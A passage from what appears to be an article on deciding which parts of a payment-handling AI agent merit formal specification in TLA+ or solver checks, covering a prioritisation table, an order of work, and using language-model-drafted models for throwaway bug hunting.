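| Crash recovery and repeated calls | Yes | A crash between two steps can cause a double payment |
| Locks and messages shared by several agents | Yes, if the agents work at the same time | The number of possible orders grows too fast for tests |
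| Rules about a single call | No | A solver can check the policy itself |
| Steps of a task | Usually not | They change often, and a program can check the workflow graph directly |
| Prompts and choice of model | No | The safety result already allows any proposal |
| Tone and quality of replies | No | Software has no exact rule to check |

Working through the first three rows in order also seems sensible. Spending limits need only a page of TLA+, and approvals add one or two variables. Crash recovery takes longer because the engineer has to separate steps that the first version combined, but the worst bugs may well be there. A company whose agent only reads documents and drafts answers for a person to send probably needs none of this.

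Cherny's result suggests an option that takes less work for everything else. If a language model can write a model of some code from a short prompt, engineers can use that model to look for bugs and then throw it away, so it needs no upkeep. It doesn't have to match the code exactly, as long as someone reproduces each bug in the real program before changing anything. Finding no bugs this way means little, however, because the model may have left out the step that fails. For the part that decides whether money leaves the account, the company needs a specification that people have read, that tests compare with the code, and that somebody updates when the bank changes its rules.
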